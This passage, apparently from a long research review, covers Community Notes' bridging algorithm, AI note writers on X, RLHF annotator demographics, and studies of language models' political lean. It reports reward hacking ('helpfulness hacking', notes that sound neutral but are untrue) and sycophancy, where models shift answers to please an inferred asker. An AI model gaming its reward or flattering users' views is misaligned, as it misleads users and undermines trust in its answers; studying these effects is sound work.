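In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) studied every rating up to December 2025, about 184 million from about 1.3 million people. A fifth of the raters supplied about 80 percent of the ratings. To estimate raters' political leanings, they used 18 million ratings of notes on posts by accounts already classified as Republican or Democratic. They scored each rater from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican). Endorsing a correction of a Republican or rejecting a correction of a Democrat moved the score toward −1. Among people with at least 30 such ratings, the average was −0.08, a slight Democratic lean.

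The most active tenth of contributors leaned Republican and were also more polarized. A measure of the distance between the two camps rose from 2.8 in the least active tenth to 4.2 in the most active. Törnberg found a similar reversal between X's membership and the people who post most about politics. But the scale reflects behavior rather than belief, so if Republican accounts posted more misleading claims during this period, someone who judged every note correctly would look like a Democrat.

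Raters also keep returning to posts by the same authors. In a fitted curve, the number of different authors whose posts a rater deals with levels off at about 430, compared with about 970 if raters chose posts at random.

To see how much the heaviest raters matter, Nudo and colleagues reran X's code without them. Removing just the ten most active people un-published 4,587 of 152,565 Helpful notes, or 3 percent. When they removed the top 10,000, the overlap between the old and new sets of Not Helpful notes fell to 69 percent. (The preprint gives 10,000 people as roughly 0.007 percent of raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is about 0.8 percent.)

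The researchers compared each of these runs with the full set of ratings, but not with a control run that removed as many ratings from people chosen at random. The top ten presumably cast a huge number of ratings, and any note near the cutoff could lose its status if a few ratings were removed, no matter whose they were. The experiment therefore shows that thousands of outcomes depend on a handful of accounts, but not that those accounts' politics are the reason.

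### Helpful notes that stay hidden

The public data can't show how many good notes the algorithm misses, because nobody knows how helpful each note truly is. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated 20,000 notes with known helpfulness and slant, and 10,750 raters with known leniency and viewpoint. They spread about 1.8 million ratings among the notes as unevenly as on X, then ran X's code on the ratings.

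In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes. With realistically sparse ratings, it generally missed more than 40 percent, and more than 80 percent when raters varied widely in leniency. When the notes themselves were highly polarized, almost 80 percent of those it published fell short of the standard. Polarization among raters made published notes more reliable, presumably because fewer one-sided notes could get approval from both sides. When people mostly rated notes that shared their own slant, the algorithm missed more helpful notes and a larger share of those it published fell short.

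Truong and colleagues also added dishonest raters who voted down helpful notes from one side. Once these raters made up about 20 percent of the crowd, they suppressed every note they targeted and left the other side's notes unaffected. At the levels of polarization and selective rating where the system was most vulnerable, 5 percent were enough to suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes. The two blocs were the same size in every run, so these simulations didn't test what happens when one side outnumbers the other.

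Notes on divisive subjects reach the public less often than notes on other subjects. In the American data that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analyzed, 39 percent of notes about scams and impersonation received Helpful status, compared with 11.7 percent on the war in Ukraine, 6 percent on presidential candidates and parties, and 5.5 percent on Israel and Palestine. In the 13 countries whose politics they mapped, the algorithm's viewpoint scale followed each country's main political division. They conclude that the system "fails by design to moderate the most polarizing content".

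A low success rate doesn't prove that the hidden notes were good, because notes about candidates may be more argumentative than notes about scams. But there is some evidence that many were. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never showed 74 percent of accurate notes about the 2024 American election.

The source a note cites can help it win support from both left and right. American notes that cited professional fact-checkers became Helpful 21 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for American notes overall. Most of the gain was among contributors on the right, whose rate rose from 15 to 27 percent, while the rate for those on the left rose from 15 to 18 percent.

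Even notes that become public may not stay public. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2 percent later lost their Helpful status. Notes about politics and health were more likely to lose that status, as were notes on posts by left-leaning authors.

Displaying a note changes who rates it. Notes received 39 percent more ratings as soon as they went public, and those that later disappeared received 90 percent more. Chuai and colleagues used past ratings to identify people who usually agreed or disagreed with a note's writer. After a note went public, the writer's usual allies rated it more favorably and the usual opponents rated it less favorably, especially if the note later disappeared. Opponents supplied only 8 percent of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When Chuai and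 colleagues reran the algorithm without the opponents' ratings, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose more than those of other notes.

Chuai and colleagues blame polarized voting rather than poor notes, pointing out that most of the new ratings were positive. That is plausible, but removing a note's most likely critics will nearly always improve its score. Some notes would also be withdrawn without any backlash. X shows a note as soon as its estimated score passes the threshold, so some notes will appear because their early ratings happened to be unusually favorable. If the early raters didn't represent the other side, a bridging algorithm ought to withdraw the note.

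### Pressure to agree

In September 2022, Twitter began to reward raters for matching a note's final status, and those who often disagreed with the outcome risked losing the ability to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and their average distance from the center of the viewpoint scale fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note suited their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of the smaller camp's ratings that went to controversial topics also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

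The researchers interpret these shifts as strategic conformity. This is hard to confirm because Twitter relaxed its standard for Helpful notes at about the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October. If the researchers are right, the reward reduces the disagreement that the bridging algorithm uses to infer where people stand. When minority raters vote with the expected winner, a one-sided note can appear to have broad support. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose votes are predictable from their own viewpoint, whether or not they agree with the majority. In their test on past data, this cut the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28 percent.

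### Evidence in the program's favor

Notes correct Republicans' posts more often than Democrats'. Renault, Mosleh and Rand argued in 2025 that bias among raters and the makeup of the user base can't fully explain the gap. A left-leaning crowd could easily propose more notes on Republicans' posts, but a bridging algorithm requires raters who usually side with Republicans to approve them too.

The worked example supports this argument when the crowd is as close to evenly split as the real one. In a crowd split six to four, going back entirely to headcounts would raise the A-slanted note's score only from 0.30 to 0.38, still below the cutoff. The size of the gap between right and left is less certain. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found Helpful notes on 12.9 percent of right-leaning Americans' annotated posts and 8.3 percent of left-leaning Americans', but they could count only posts that users hadn't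 deleted. If people on the left delete corrected posts more often, the true gap is smaller.

Chuai and colleagues also cite experiments in which fairly small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged accuracy nearly as well as professional fact-checkers. The experimenters set that balance themselves, which Community Notes can't do with volunteers. But its results also hold up where researchers have checked them. Mohammadi and colleagues report substantial agreement between contributors and professionals, and Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. These findings are compatible with the simulations, because most of the notes an algorithm publishes can be accurate even if it withholds many others that deserve publication.

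### Training a model on the bridging score

A score that discounts one-sided approval could also serve as a reward in training. Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, calling it reinforcement learning from community feedback. Three of them work on Community Notes at X.

Under the proposal, a language model drafts a note, and a reward model trained on past ratings predicts how different types of users would rate it. The system combines these simulated ratings to estimate the score, i_n, that the bridging algorithm would give the note. That estimate serves as the reward in otherwise ordinary RLHF.

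Changing the reward can make a large difference. In the nine-to-one crowd, rewriting the slanted note so that B likes it as much as A does would raise its average approval from 82 to 90 percent, so training on averages would only weakly favor the rewrite. With the blocs at +1 and −1, the same rewrite raises the bridging score from 0.3 to 0.7. The developer also chooses the mix of simulated raters, so the larger bloc doesn't have to dominate the reward even if it supplies most of the data.

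But the quality of the simulations is limited by the ratings they are based on. If few members of B have rated notes on a subject, the reward model has little data for predicting B's views, and it has no data at all on people who never joined the program. Notes on the most divisive subjects also rarely become Helpful, so a model would have few successful examples on those subjects.

Li and colleagues warn that the model could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but aren't true, because the reward measures approval across viewpoints rather than accuracy. They call this "helpfulness hacking." Better models could make it worse by assembling convincing evidence for almost any claim. The model might also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest an extra reward for notes that are new in style or framing. They also worry that too many AI notes could overwhelm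 raters and discourage human writers, leaving the model a less diverse group of people to learn from.

### AI note writers in use

X opened the program to AI writers in September 2025. Humans still do all of the rating, and X labels the notes as AI-written.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer for three months. It used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was needed and to write it. They gave the models instructions but didn't train them on ratings. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

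On average, raters on the left, on the right and in the neutral group all rated the AI notes higher than the human notes, but the advantage was much smaller on the right. After adjusting for differences between individual notes and raters, it was 0.098 among neutral raters, 0.095 on the left and 0.012 on the right, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second version of the analysis, which treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, the fitted curve implies that raters beyond about +0.55 on the right would prefer human notes, while on the left the advantage for AI notes lasts until about −1.

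The choice of sources may be one reason, though the study doesn't test this. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7 percent of its notes and posts on X in 4.2 percent, whereas human writers cited Reuters in 1.6 percent and posts on X in 18.7 percent. The AI also misread jokes and opinions as factual claims. On posts with both kinds of note, critics marked AI notes as unnecessary 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for human notes.

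Despite their higher ratings, only 13 percent of the AI notes reached Helpful status and were published, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this partly to timing, because AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and later notes collect fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many reached Helpful status wasn't statistically significant.

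In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, called it "continuous learning from community feedback" in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). The feature attracts an even narrower group than ordinary rating does. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that its raters had cast an average of 936 ratings, compared with 252 for raters of other notes, and were more polarized. Their suggestions improved the drafts, though suggestions from people at the political extremes improved them less. Of the collaborative notes, 1.8 percent reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9 percent of human notes. Few people rated them,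 and most who rated one version didn't return to rate the next.

X trains a model for its own automated system, the Community Writer, which in June 2026 wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that became Helpful. Miller and colleagues describe the model, CN Grok, as a custom version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data about what people had found helpful. At least one deployed writer therefore learns from the community's judgments. The description of CN Grok doesn't mention simulated raters or say what the training rewards, so it isn't publicly known whether the model learns by the method that Li and colleagues proposed.

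How much the crowd's makeup can influence the model depends on what is used as the reward. If the reward is a note's final status or its bridging score, CN Grok inherits the algorithm's correction along with its errors. If the reward is the raw ratings, the fifth of raters who supply 80 percent of the ratings have most of the influence.

The stages after training also favor notes likely to win approval. CN Grok and an ordinary version of Grok each write up to three drafts, and a scoring model picks the best from each. Another version of Grok, also trained on Community Notes data, rejects drafts that seem unlikely to become Helpful. Once raters can see the notes, a further model deletes those with poor early ratings, counting ratings separately from each side of the viewpoint scale and from the middle.

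This selection makes the system efficient. The Community Writer produced more than half of the Helpful notes while using only 22 percent of contributors' ratings. But it also means that a filter built on earlier ratings has already screened a growing share of what people rate and what later models can learn from. Miller and colleagues compare the Community Writer with other writers by topic, speed and use of ratings. They do not compare how raters on the left and right judge the notes, which is where Li and Bakker found the largest difference.

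## Who the annotators were, and whose opinions the models came to express

Unlike X's algorithm, standard RLHF doesn't estimate each rater's viewpoint. To work out whose opinions a chatbot has picked up, researchers have instead compared what developers publish about their annotators with how the finished models answer opinion polls. For OpenAI's early models, the annotators' backgrounds and the models' answers seemed to match, since most of the annotators had degrees and the answers moved toward those of educated liberals, but it is much harder to show that the annotators' backgrounds caused the shift.

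### Forty contractors and 13,000 volunteers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applicants took a screening test. OpenAI wanted people who could spot harmful answers and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and it also considered how often applicants agreed with its researchers. It kept the team small so the researchers could stay in close contact with the contractors.

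The demographic figures appear to come from 19 contractors who answered a survey, so one person can noticeably shift a percentage. The nationalities work out to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. None of the respondents was 65 or older. The survey didn't ask about politics.

OpenAssistant let volunteers sign up through a website without a screening test, and relied on moderators and other volunteers to remove spam. The figures given earlier for contributors' sex and age come from a survey that just 270 people, about 2 percent of the volunteers, answered. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), who report the survey in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, advertised it on the project's Discord chat server and expect that active contributors were more likely to respond. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the average volunteer,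 but it may represent the average contribution better, because a small number of heavy users produced a large share of the data.

| | InstructGPT | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 40 paid contractors | More than 13,000 volunteers |
| Selection | Screening test, agreement with researchers | Open sign-up, with moderation |
| Survey respondents | 19 | 270 |
| Age | 74% under 35 | Median of 26 |
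| Sex | 50% male, 44% female, 6% nonbinary or other | 89% male |
| Education | 89% had a degree | Varied |
| Language | Data over 96% English | 35 languages, mainly English and Spanish |

Publicity partly determined who joined OpenAssistant. Kilcher and colleagues say the dataset contains a large amount of Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning promoted the project.

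The two projects also handled disagreement differently. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, but OpenAI usually had only one of them judge each comparison to save money. OpenAssistant's settings required three people to rank each set of answers, and a voting rule merged their rankings, giving priority to the preferences with the most support. If the survey is accurate and the three rankers were a random draw, men would have outnumbered women on about 97 percent of these panels. This matters only where men and women rank answers differently, and the guidelines told volunteers not to rank by their personal beliefs.

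Other developers published similar details in this period. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes a survey of 21 annotators, who were more likely to be White and American. *WebGPT* (2021), about an OpenAI model that searched the web, reports that five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges that its annotators, who were disproportionately aged 25 to 34, may not reflect its users. DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) drew only on UK residents, and breaks them down by household income, sexual orientation and other traits, but not by politics.

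Kilcher and colleagues wrote in 2023 that feedback data "often remains proprietary", and in 2026 Ziems and colleagues still described the people who produce it as an often invisible workforce. When a developer keeps this data private and publishes no breakdown of its annotators, nobody outside the company can compare the model's opinions with the annotators' opinions.

### Comparing a model with 60 groups of Americans

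*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked large panels of Americans. Pew records respondents' age, income, religion, party and other traits, so the researchers could compare a model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could show it a question with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter instead of relying on a single reply. One question was how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. In the paper's illustration, an OpenAI model answering as a Democrat assigns about 55 percent probability to "a great deal", 45 percent to "a fair amount" and almost none to the other two options.

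To compare two sets of answers, Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability that has to move to turn one set into the other, multiplied by how many options it moves. They then converted the distance into a score between 0 and 1:

alignment = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

Suppose a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across the four options. The distance between the group's answers and the model's is 0.55, so the alignment is 1 − 0.55/3, or 0.82. The full test averages this score over many questions. The score takes into account the order of the options, which some measures ignore, so "a fair amount" counts as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" does.

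The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were base models, which had only learned to predict internet text, and the others were trained further on human feedback. All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. The base models came closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious. But AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models.

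OpenAI's models generally leaned liberal, but their answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually made its answers match that group's slightly better, but models still matched some groups better than others.

Feedback training also seems to have made the answers much less varied. The newest OpenAI model in the study, text-davinci-003, typically assigned more than 99 percent probability to one option, and its answers gave President Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. They resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. RLHF can exaggerate a majority view in this way when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weak.

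This certainty lowers a model's score whatever political views it expresses. In the gun example, a model that assigned all its probability to "a great deal" would score only 0.67 against the group, even though that is the group's most popular answer. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model expresses unpopular opinions.

Newer models still lean left on Pew's questions. In April 2026, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel) tested six models from five developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 percent of the 1,540 questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 questions that most divided the parties. These developers presumably didn't all use the same annotators, so the quirks of InstructGPT's 40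 contractors can't explain the whole pattern.

### Whose opinions reward models reward

A reward model learns directly from raters' choices, whereas a chatbot's answers reflect every stage of its training. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, therefore tested seven openly available reward models, three of them from OpenAssistant. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions from OpinionQA. Yang then took the exponential of each score and scaled the results to add up to 100 percent, giving a distribution of answers to compare with people's. A second test used *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), whose deliberately diverse sample still skews White, Western and educated.

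How well a reward model matched respondents overall depended mostly on the model, with alignment on PRISM ranging from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across the seven models; the average rank correlation on OpinionQA was 0.67. The order was most consistent for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much less consistent for ethnic groups (0.30).

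The models' opinions best matched those of people from the American South and people with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked well. The match was worst for some religious groups and for people with more extreme political views.

Yang then tried to steer the reward models toward particular groups with a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer stating the person's background. These had at most a small effect, and most of the models matched the groups better without them. Yang ran the models in 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

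The results for these reward models look more like those for OpinionQA's base models than those for OpenAI's feedback-trained chatbots, which fitted educated liberals best. That could be because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of the opinions it expressed before training on ratings may remain. There is no obvious reason why a pool of mostly young, male AI enthusiasts would produce a preference for the views of less educated Southerners.

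The scoring method may also favor groups whose members disagree. When a reward model gives every answer about the same score, Yang's conversion produces a nearly even split. On a question with two options, an even split has an alignment of 0.90 with a group divided 60 to 40, but only 0.55 with one divided 95 to 5. People at the political extremes are more likely to agree among themselves, so a reward model that barely distinguishes between answers would appear to fit them worst. The groups would also rank in a similar order across several such models.

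### Did the opinions come from the annotators?

Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups OpenAI's models moved toward resemble InstructGPT's contractors. The clearest resemblance is in education. The published figures don't cover the contractors' politics or incomes. Most of those surveyed weren't American, so they may not fit American political categories. About a fifth of those surveyed came from Bangladesh, where most people are Muslim, yet Muslims weren't among the groups the models moved toward.

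The age comparison is weaker still. Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the contractors were over 65 and that the models represented people in that age group poorly. But all nine models had this problem, including base models that had received no feedback from annotators. For older people, at least, the text the models first learned from is a simpler explanation.

AI21's model shows that training on human feedback doesn't always move the opinions a model expresses toward those of educated liberals. The comparison can't establish why the two companies' models differ, because the companies may have used different annotators, instructions and training methods as well as different base models.

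Written instructions to annotators can change a model regardless of who follows them. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a simple question had a clear answer. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Contractors with any political views could have taught the model this habit by following those instructions.

The researchers also favored applicants who agreed with them, and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They therefore list their own preferences among those the model learned, along with the preferences of the customers whose prompts they used. Many of these customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased it toward the company's networks. Ziems and colleagues add that clients and project managers often decide which values annotators should apply. Annotators can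 therefore pass on a company's policy to a model even if they don't agree with it.

Even a detailed demographic table may reveal little about how people rate. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 American annotators had judged texts for politeness, offensiveness, intimacy, sentiment or safety. They trained Meta's openly available Llama 3 to predict each person's ratings, using the kind of output layer found in reward models. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

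When the training data included other ratings by the same person, demographics improved the predictions slightly, and the annotator's identification number improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics added almost nothing. The earlier gain came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique and so identified them, as the number did. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite research on several datasets in which annotators' characteristics explained less than 10 percent of the variation in ratings.

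This makes it risky to infer contractors' opinions from their age and education, but the composition of a rater pool still matters. Suppose a country has two equally large groups, and 66 percent of one and 34 percent of the other prefer answer X. Group membership explains only about 10 percent of the variation in preferences. Yet if nine in ten raters come from the first group, measured support for X will be 63 percent, compared with 50 percent in the country as a whole.

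The five datasets also contain judgments of tone and safety rather than votes on policy, and the study didn't include party or ideology among its demographic traits. The success of the identification numbers suggests that individual annotators have consistent habits, which could matter a great deal in a project like WebGPT, where five people supplied half the data.

### When the answer depends on who is asking

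Researchers who give models opinion tests usually assume that a model has a fixed political position. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the results also depend on what kind of user the model infers. Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they adjust their answers to suit the user. A bare list of survey questions might suggest a particular kind of user even if the prompt doesn't mention one.

To test this, the researchers again asked the same six models the 500 Pew questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans. They kept the questions and answer options the same, but in some runs they first added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In others, they presented the person asking as a progressive Democrat. For the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer that person would want to hear.

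| Who is asking | Questions where a model's answers were closer to Democrats' | Replies naming the Democratic answer as the one wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

On average, the conservative introduction moved answers 0.081 toward Republicans' on the scale from 0 to 1, while the progressive one moved them 0.010 toward Democrats'. Törnberg and Schimmel report this as an eightfold asymmetry. All six models showed an asymmetry, but its size depends on the measure. The share of questions on which answers were closer to Democrats' shifted by 28 to 62 percentage points with the conservative introduction and 10 to 17 with the progressive one, which is closer to a threefold difference. A separate statistical analysis of individual questions gave a ratio of about 13.

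Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the models already answer an unnamed user as if that user wanted a liberal answer, so stating that preference changes little. When they asked the models to describe this user, 94 percent of replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Introducing the user as a university researcher who audits AI hardly changed the answers.

The models might instead have treated "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation because the models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). This is weak evidence because there were only six models, and if the sentence moves them all to roughly the same position, those that start further left will move further whatever the cause.

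The left lean also remains when the asker is an ordinary person. The researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework, and a retiree who had received the survey by mail. On the 30 most divisive questions, these introductions changed the answers by no more than 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real under the usual test conditions, but say it poorly predicts the answers a user with known politics will get.

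Annotators can also influence a model's apparent politics by making it sycophantic. Törnberg and Schimmel note that people who rate answers tend to prefer those they agree with, which may teach a chatbot to agree with whoever is asking. Conservative raters could teach that habit as easily as liberal ones. Polling a finished model can't separate this habit from opinions learned from the raters, so some researchers have trained copies of one model on different groups' ratings.

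## Training the same model on different groups' ratings

Researchers working with smaller models can test how raters influence a model by training each of several copies on a different group's ratings, using the same method, and comparing the results. The copies start with the same tendencies from pretraining, so any difference between them must come from the ratings or from chance. OpenAI never published a second InstructGPT tuned by 40 different contractors, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the raters shaped the views expressed in its answers.

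It also helps to compare the trained copies with each other as well as with the original. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one version of a model to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer Southern teams, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved well away from the original's, but usually in similar ways and without a clear lean. A researcher who had trained only the Southern version might have wrongly attributed the change to its preference for Southern teams.

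Experimenters can't assign people an ideology, so a pool of conservative raters may also be older or more male than a pool of liberal raters. This makes it hard for researchers to isolate the effect of ideology. It matters less to a developer, because when one group dominates the ratings, they reflect all of that group's traits together.

### Ratings from 1,095 Americans and Germans

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected the largest set of human ratings in these experiments for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the research platform Prolific and paid them to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a small open model without safety filtering, so some were offensive. To vary the answers further, they sometimes told the model to respond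 as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a promoter of equality.

Each participant rated five answers on five dimensions, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The dimensions were toxicity (rudeness, threats or attacks on a group), stereotypical bias about gender, emotional awareness (recognizing and considering the user's feelings), sensitivity and openness, and helpfulness. Participants rated each dimension on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each answer had about three raters on average, and their ratings differed about 85 percent of the time.

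Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men rated answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and 21 percent less stereotypically biased. Conservatives rated answers 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and 28 percent more sensitive. (The abstract gives 27.9 percent for emotional awareness, but the regression tables give that figure for sensitivity.) Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly on toxicity, bias or helpfulness. Black participants rated answers 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did, and 58 percent more sensitive.

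These percentages are changes in odds, and the differences in the share of people who agree are smaller. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, odds 18 percent lower would mean that about 45 percent of otherwise similar men agreed. If half of liberals found an answer emotionally aware, about 56 percent of conservatives would.

### How far the trained copies differed

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models, each with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of different groups. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and White with Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the copies' answers from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

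Averaged over the seven models, the copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The share of answers showing emotional awareness was 4.9 percentage points higher for copies trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and it differed by 4.6 points between copies trained on White and Black participants' ratings. Training on ratings of one dimension produced no detectable group differences on the other. For example, copies trained on women's toxicity ratings were not detectably more emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

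DPO learns from comparisons between answers, so its results depend on which answers a group rates highest and how consistently, not on how generous its ratings are overall. The emotional-awareness results can therefore run opposite to the ratings, which were higher among conservatives and Black participants. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by 0.083, so both groups in a comparison may have moved the model in the same direction, one more than the other. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), an experiment on rebalancing raters, warns that different training data can move a model by different amounts even when the number of training steps is the same.

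The judge, GPT-4o-mini, could also have produced part of the gap. It applies one standard of emotional awareness, and if that standard is closer to liberals' than to conservatives', the liberal copy will score better. Two human experts agreed with the judge 85 percent of the time on a sample of 50 answers, which suggests that its scores are fairly accurate by the experts' standard. But conservatives might still have preferred the copy trained on conservative ratings.

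The samples were also small. With 138 Black participants rating five answers each, the copies for that comparison had at most 690 ratings per group, spread over 1,761 answers. Most of the answers that one group rated would be missing from the other group's set. The same two sets of ratings presumably trained all seven models, so their agreement could still be due to which participants happened to rate which answers.

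### Raters compared with methods

The same study varied what a developer does with the ratings. The table shows how much each choice changed the toxicity score, with the option that gave less toxic answers named first.

| Comparison | Difference in toxicity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | 0.044 |
| Every rating kept or majority vote | 0.084 |
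| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |
| Every rating kept or only unanimous ratings | 0.203 |

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, has the model write several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above their average. In this comparison, the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, and DPO also raised emotional awareness more than GRPO did, by 0.084 against 0.029.

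Some of these differences reflect the amount of data. Keeping every rating gave the model 5,475 examples, while majority voting left one label for each of the 1,761 answers, and the unanimity rule discarded most of the answers. But the amount of data can't explain all the differences, because averaging the ratings also left one label per answer, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating (0.242) and much more than majority voting (0.158). With about three raters and five options, many of the votes must have been ties, which the researchers broke at random. That would explain why majority voting reduced toxicity only slightly more than using just the first person's rating (0.146).

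So the method mattered more than the sex of the raters, at least for toxicity. Extending this result to politics would be a mistake, because the researchers had decided in advance that toxic answers should lose, and the raters only helped to identify them. In that case, a better method trains the model more effectively to avoid toxic answers. But when raters disagree about which answer should win, as with the disputed tax, a more effective method can move the model further toward the larger group's preference.

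### Democrats' and Republicans' opinions

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey opinions about public questions instead of people's ratings of a chatbot. They used the Pew survey questions in OpinionQA and the answers of 13 groups of Americans, defined by party, sex, education, income or marital status. A language model rewrote each question as a casual message to a chatbot and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. In every training pair, the winning reply argued for the group's most common answer and the losing reply for a different one. The Democratic and Republican datasets each had 28,170 pairs, covering the same 939 questions.

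The researchers used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained a separate version for each group by supervised fine-tuning, which used only the winning replies, and by DPO, which used both the winning and losing replies. For comparison, they gave the original models a one-line description of the user's group. They tested all the versions on 265 questions left out of the training. The table shows how often a model's preferred answer matched the group's most common answer, averaged over the four models.

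| Target group | Original | Told the user's group | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 42% | 46% | 53% |
| Republicans | 35% | 38% | 39% | 42% |
| Women | 39% | 40% | 48% | 48% |
| Men | 41% | 41% | 42% | 44% |

On questions where the two parties' most common answers differed, each DPO version picked its own party's answer about 27 percentage points more often than the other party's version did. Training on a group's opinions therefore also changed the model's answers to questions that weren't in its training data, and the effect was much larger than that of telling the model the user's party (6 points).

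The original models matched Democrats' answers more often than Republicans', and DPO with equal amounts of data from each group widened the gap from about 6 points to 12. All four models showed this difference in gains, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 1 to 11 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training a left-leaning model toward Republican opinions may work against its existing lean. They didn't test this, and Republicans' answers may also have been less uniform or harder to learn.

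### Advice to people who were in the wrong

The study mainly aimed to look for side effects. Training a model on the opinions a group likes to hear could teach it to please people more generally. Zhao and colleagues use the term "group alignment-induced sycophancy" for how much more or less readily a model affirms or defers to users after training on one group's opinions than it did before.

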